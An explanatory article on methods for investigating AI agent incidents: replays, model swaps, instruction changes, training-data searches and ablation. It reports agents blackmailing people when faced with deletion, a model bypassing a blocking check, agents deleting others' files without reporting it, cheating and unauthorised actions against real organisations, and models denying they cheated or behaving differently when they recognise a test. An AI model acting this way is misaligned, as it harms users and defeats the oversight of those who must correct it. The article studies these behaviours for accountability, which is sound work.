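METR published a proposal for outside investigations on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to establish how the agent's reasoning developed, whether it deceived anyone and whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR also wants them to check whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fix would reliably address the cause. It accepts that this could take months and suggests publishing basic facts sooner.

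The right fix depends largely on what the agent was trying to do and whether it knew its actions weren't allowed. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post about investigating models' motives, applies Shah and colleagues' distinction between mistakes and knowing misalignment. A simple block on destructive commands may be enough for a confused model, but a model that intends to get past it may find another way.

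The post lists ten alarming cases that turned out to have more innocent explanations. In one, Hopman and colleagues studied tests in which Claude Opus 4.1 faced deletion and blackmailed people in 86% of runs. When they removed an instruction to consider what its situation implied for its goals, the rate fell to 18%. This is good evidence that the instruction caused much of the blackmail, though 18% is still a high rate.

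*Model Incrimination*, a research paper, proposes forming explanations for a model's behavior and testing what each one predicts. In one case, researchers asked Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to submit a small change to a software library, but an automatic check blocked the change because the library was full of old errors. In 13% of runs, Kimi bypassed the check despite instructions not to. It did this less often when there were fewer errors, as expected if it was avoiding the work of fixing them. If it had sincerely thought that the errors should stay, it should sometimes have said so when asked about the situation in the third person, but it never did. The researchers also looked for attempts to hide the shortcut and found none. They concluded that Kimi was, in effect, lazy, and that there was no good evidence of anything worse.

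METR has also tried to rate incidents on common scales. Its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains the two scores each incident received: overreach, which is how far the agent knowingly went beyond the scope and boundaries its user intended, and deceptiveness, which is how far it went to avoid detection or conceal what it had done.

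Overreach and deceptiveness are better scored separately because they need different safeguards. An agent that deletes a database and says so would score high for overreach and low for deceptiveness, and tighter permissions would stop it. An agent that stays within its permissions but invents a test result would score low for overreach and high for deceptiveness, and somebody would have to check its work independently.

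However, the word "knowingly" means that scorers must decide what the agent knew before they can measure overreach. The 44 incidents also came from companies' public documents, private reports to METR and METR's own tests, so they can't show how often agents misbehave or which company's agents are worst. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely overreached or deceived to finish, or to appear to have finished. Somebody set those tasks, so this pattern alone doesn't show how much of the behavior came from the model and how much from the setup.

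### Replaying the case

A log shows what an agent did once. To find out how often it does the same thing, an investigator can restore the model version, instructions, files and permissions, and run the job many times, as Amazon could have done with Kiro. If the failure never recurs, either it was rare or the replay is missing something that contributed to it.

Replaying the run from several points can show when things went wrong. Suppose the agent deletes the database in 20% of replays from the start, 35% from the moment it discovers the outdated layout, and 96% from the moment it writes "I'll begin with a clean database." Most of the increase occurs between the last two points, so the investigator should look there.

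A late restart also carries over everything the agent has already done. Anthropic tested this by replaying the Mythos 5 incident with an added reminder to stay within the permitted systems. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it read, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. The model's own recent actions seem to have led it to continue.

To replay an incident, investigators need the saved conversation and a copy of the files as they were at the time. They can't restore a live website to its earlier state. Anthropic had another Claude model imitate the missing responses, which is a sensible substitute, but an unconvincing imitation could change how the model being tested behaves.

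### Swapping the model

Replays with a different model are the most direct way to see what the original model added, but the result depends on the substitute, and newer models aren't always more careful. Anthropic tried nine models in its replays. At the point where Opus 5 almost never held back, the older Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 held back about 85% of the time.

Public tests now compare many more models. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a measure of how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one, an agent had to free up space in a store of files that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without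 reporting it. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives more of the ranking:

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

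Every model was given the same tasks, so a gap this wide is hard to explain without differences between the models. Under the tool framing, we would expect similar requests to produce similar results. The two Google models also differ greatly from each other, so a model's developer is a poor guide to its behavior.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has comparable figures from the incident in which Mythos 5 targeted a real software project. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that it ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, and that agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of those runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two in a single run by GPT-5.6 Sol. That gives the following breakdown:

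| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised action |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 |

If Mythos 5 and Sol had the same tendency, Mythos 5 would account for at least nine of the ten bad runs by chance less than 2% of the time. But that calculation treats the runs as independent, and they weren't. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and used what it had left. One Mythos 5 agent took most of the actions in a single sustained effort. The nine runs may therefore be much weaker evidence than nine separate decisions would be.

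A mistake in the setup also contributed. In some runs, the instructions wrongly led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the exercise without going beyond the intended task. If Mythos 5 got more of those runs than Sol, the table exaggerates the difference between them. However, AISI found that agents sometimes went beyond the task even when they had everything they needed to solve the exercise as intended, so the mistake can't fully explain the behavior.

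### What a difference in rates proves about one accident

Suppose that an agent running on Gemini 3.8 Flash deletes another team's files at a real company. In 1,000 runs of Gray Swan's scenarios, that model would cheat about 628 times and GPT-6.2 Astra about 8 times. At least 620 of the 628 cases, or about 99%, would therefore not have happened with Astra. That percentage applies to Gray Swan's scenarios, and the chance that the choice of model made the difference at the company may be different.

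That would be right for a cheating run picked at random from Gray Swan's test, but the company's accident didn't come from that test. The score is an average over 25 scenarios. A model that always cheats in 16 of them and never in the other nine would score 64%, and if the company's job resembled one of the nine, the average would be badly misleading. The job might also be one where every model does the same thing. The published rates give a good reason to suspect the model, but the investigator still has to rerun the job.

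Small changes in a situation can greatly change how a model behaves. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* reports that Gemini 3.5 Flash, an earlier model, often cheated at puzzles and that instructions did little to stop it. When the researchers had it play against a human, most of the cheating disappeared. A behavior may therefore be more or less common in actual use than in tests.

A model with a good score could still be the source of an accident. At a rate of 0.8%, Astra would cheat about 80 times in 10,000 jobs as tempting as Gray Swan's.

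AISI's figures also come from a small number of runs. At the observed rates, at least 86% of the bad Mythos 5 runs would have gone well with Sol. But Sol's one bad run in 35 is also compatible with a true rate of about 15%, which would lower that minimum to less than 30%. Even a precise figure would not count against the setup as a cause, because closing the internet connection could have prevented the same bad runs.

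### Changing the instructions

Investigators test the setup by keeping the model the same and changing what surrounds it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises under three sets of instructions. One set didn't mention cheating, another told the models to solve each exercise legitimately, and the strictest listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant failure. The rate of cheating fell from 33.0% under the mildest instructions to 8.5% under the strictest.

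Better instructions therefore prevented about three-quarters of the cheating. OpenAI's hundredfold drop was larger, but OpenAI had also changed the harness. Eight models still cheated to pass some exercises, even under the strictest instructions. Kouremetis also reports that the instructions made four models cheat more, but the evidence for this is weaker. The study has 1,518 runs, so each model tried each exercise only once under each set of instructions. With only 23 runs per model under each set, one or two extra cases of cheating could be chance.

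A large drop proves that the instructions mattered, but whether leaving them out was a mistake depends on what a careful person would have thought necessary. Few people who hire a bookkeeper would think to tell them not to destroy the accounts. AISI says it hadn't told its agents to avoid deceiving people because it wasn't clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. That was a reasonable assumption for earlier models, but AISI admits that it was too slow to revisit its precautions as models improved.

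Investigators can also change the evidence a model sees. Anthropic did this with its internal research model, which had backed off in only 5.5% of replays after recognising a real company. The model never backed off when Anthropic replaced the company's name with an invented one. It did so every time Anthropic inserted a statement into its reasoning that the company was real, so, like Mythos 5, it needed the fact stated explicitly.

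*Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior in the Wild with Counterfactual Experiments* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automates much of this work. The system looks for unexpected behaviour in models and tests possible explanations by editing the prompt. This could make such tests practical for minor incidents, which nobody would otherwise investigate.

### Searching the training records

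If bad behaviour persists when the wording changes but mostly disappears when a different model is used, the next thing to examine is the model's training. According to The Decoder, AISI concluded from a separate study of cheating that training techniques substantially shape this behaviour and that capability alone doesn't explain it.

Developers have too many training records to read, so they use an AI classifier to search for behaviour similar to the failure. They want to know how often it occurred, whether it earned rewards and whether it became more common. OpenAI found that cheating had increased during training. Anthropic found no such increase when it searched for the biased reasoning behind the Mythos 5 incident. Mild forms of that reasoning appeared in 3.4% of the model's training exercises early on and 2.0% later.

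Anthropic also looked for cases in which Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest behaviour because a website was only simulated, and found them in about 0.025% of exercises. They were concentrated in computer tasks, including some where the intended solution wasn't available. The model was right that those websites were simulated, but it may have learned to assume a website is simulated whenever it is unsure.

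These results make it less likely that training directly rewarded the habit. They don't rule it out, because some exercises could have sustained a habit that others were reducing. An increase would have suggested that training rewarded the habit but wouldn't have proved it, since a model changes in many ways at once during training.

### Removing part of the training data

The stronger test, called an ablation, is to remove the suspect material, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour goes away. According to The Decoder, METR recommends it for the most thorough investigations.

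Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, looked for the source of a harmful behaviour in OLMo 2, a family of models whose developers publish versions from partway through training. The behaviour had appeared during a stage in which the model learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better. The researchers ranked the training examples to find those most likely to be responsible. They then either removed the top 30,000 or swapped which answer was marked as better, and repeated the stage from the same starting point. They also repeated it with the original data, to separate the effect of the changes from the effect of training again.

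Anthropic's experiment with extra exercises on limits used the same logic in reverse, by adding material instead of taking it away.

Ablation can be too coarse to identify which exercises caused a failure. If the invented agent's developer removed every exercise that involved a database, the deletions would probably become much rarer, but the agent might also be useless with databases. The result would show that the habit came from somewhere in those exercises. To find out which ones, the developer would have to remove smaller groups and retrain each time, which is expensive with a large model.

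### Models' explanations and awareness of tests

Asking the agent why it did something takes much less work than any of these experiments, but the answers are unreliable. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the five models in AISI's cheating study would not admit to cheating when asked. AISI detected the cheating with an automatic monitor, which can miss cases, so the true rates are probably higher than the published ones.

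The wording of a question can also change the answer. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.7 whether it was authorised to access the real company's system, it answered yes 75% of the time. When Anthropic then asked who had granted permission and whether that permission covered a real company's system, the model always answered that it did not. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to an ordinary question and in 27% when Anthropic described the answer as a private note. An investigator who asked only one version could misjudge what the model knew.

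The reasoning that a model writes as it works is more useful, but it may not reflect what drives its behaviour. Anthropic therefore weighs it against the alternatives the model had and what it did in similar runs. OpenAI has also called for ways of auditing models that go beyond reading their reasoning. Tools that read a model's internal activity are one option, but Karvonen and colleagues found that AI investigators using them were no better at predicting how an edited prompt would change a model's behaviour than those who only read the transcript. For now, the best check on an explanation is to change the situation, run it again, and see whether the explanation predicted the result.

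Even a rerun can mislead if the model recognises that it is being tested, because it may then behave better or worse than it would in real use. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them, which prevents memorised answers but doesn't stop a model from recognising an artificial situation. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* cites Lindner and colleagues, who found that Gemini models sometimes recognised a test for a particular bad action and deliberately took that action. Replays that start from a real log should suffer less from this problem than invented scenarios, because most of what the model sees really happened.

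### Who can run the tests

Customers can do more of this work than they may realise:

| Test | Who can usually run it |
|---|---|
| Replay | Anyone with the saved files and access to the same model version |
| Swap the model | The same people, if they can also use other models |
| Change the instructions or permissions | The same people |
| Search the training records | The developer, or outsiders with its permission |
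| Remove training data and retrain | The developer, or anyone if the training data are public |

The hypothetical company could copy its code, fill a test database with made-up records and repeat the job a hundred times with each of three models. It would learn a good deal about the agent without examining its internal workings. The main obstacle is that developers update and withdraw models, so the version that caused the accident may no longer be available.

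Outsiders can't trace a model's habit back to training without the developer's help. METR wants independent investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data with classifiers. Ezell and colleagues suggest that after serious incidents, developers could offer supervised access on their own premises to protect trade secrets.

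Without such access, the developer investigates itself. Ezell and colleagues warn that developers may not use the best methods and have little incentive to share what they find. AISI built the setup for its exercise but not the models, so unlike a developer, it had more to gain from blaming the models, although it named several of its own choices as causes. It plans to have METR review the incident, and Anthropic intends to study the same transcripts. Those reviews would be easier to compare if all three organisations published how often each model repeated the behaviour under the same conditions.
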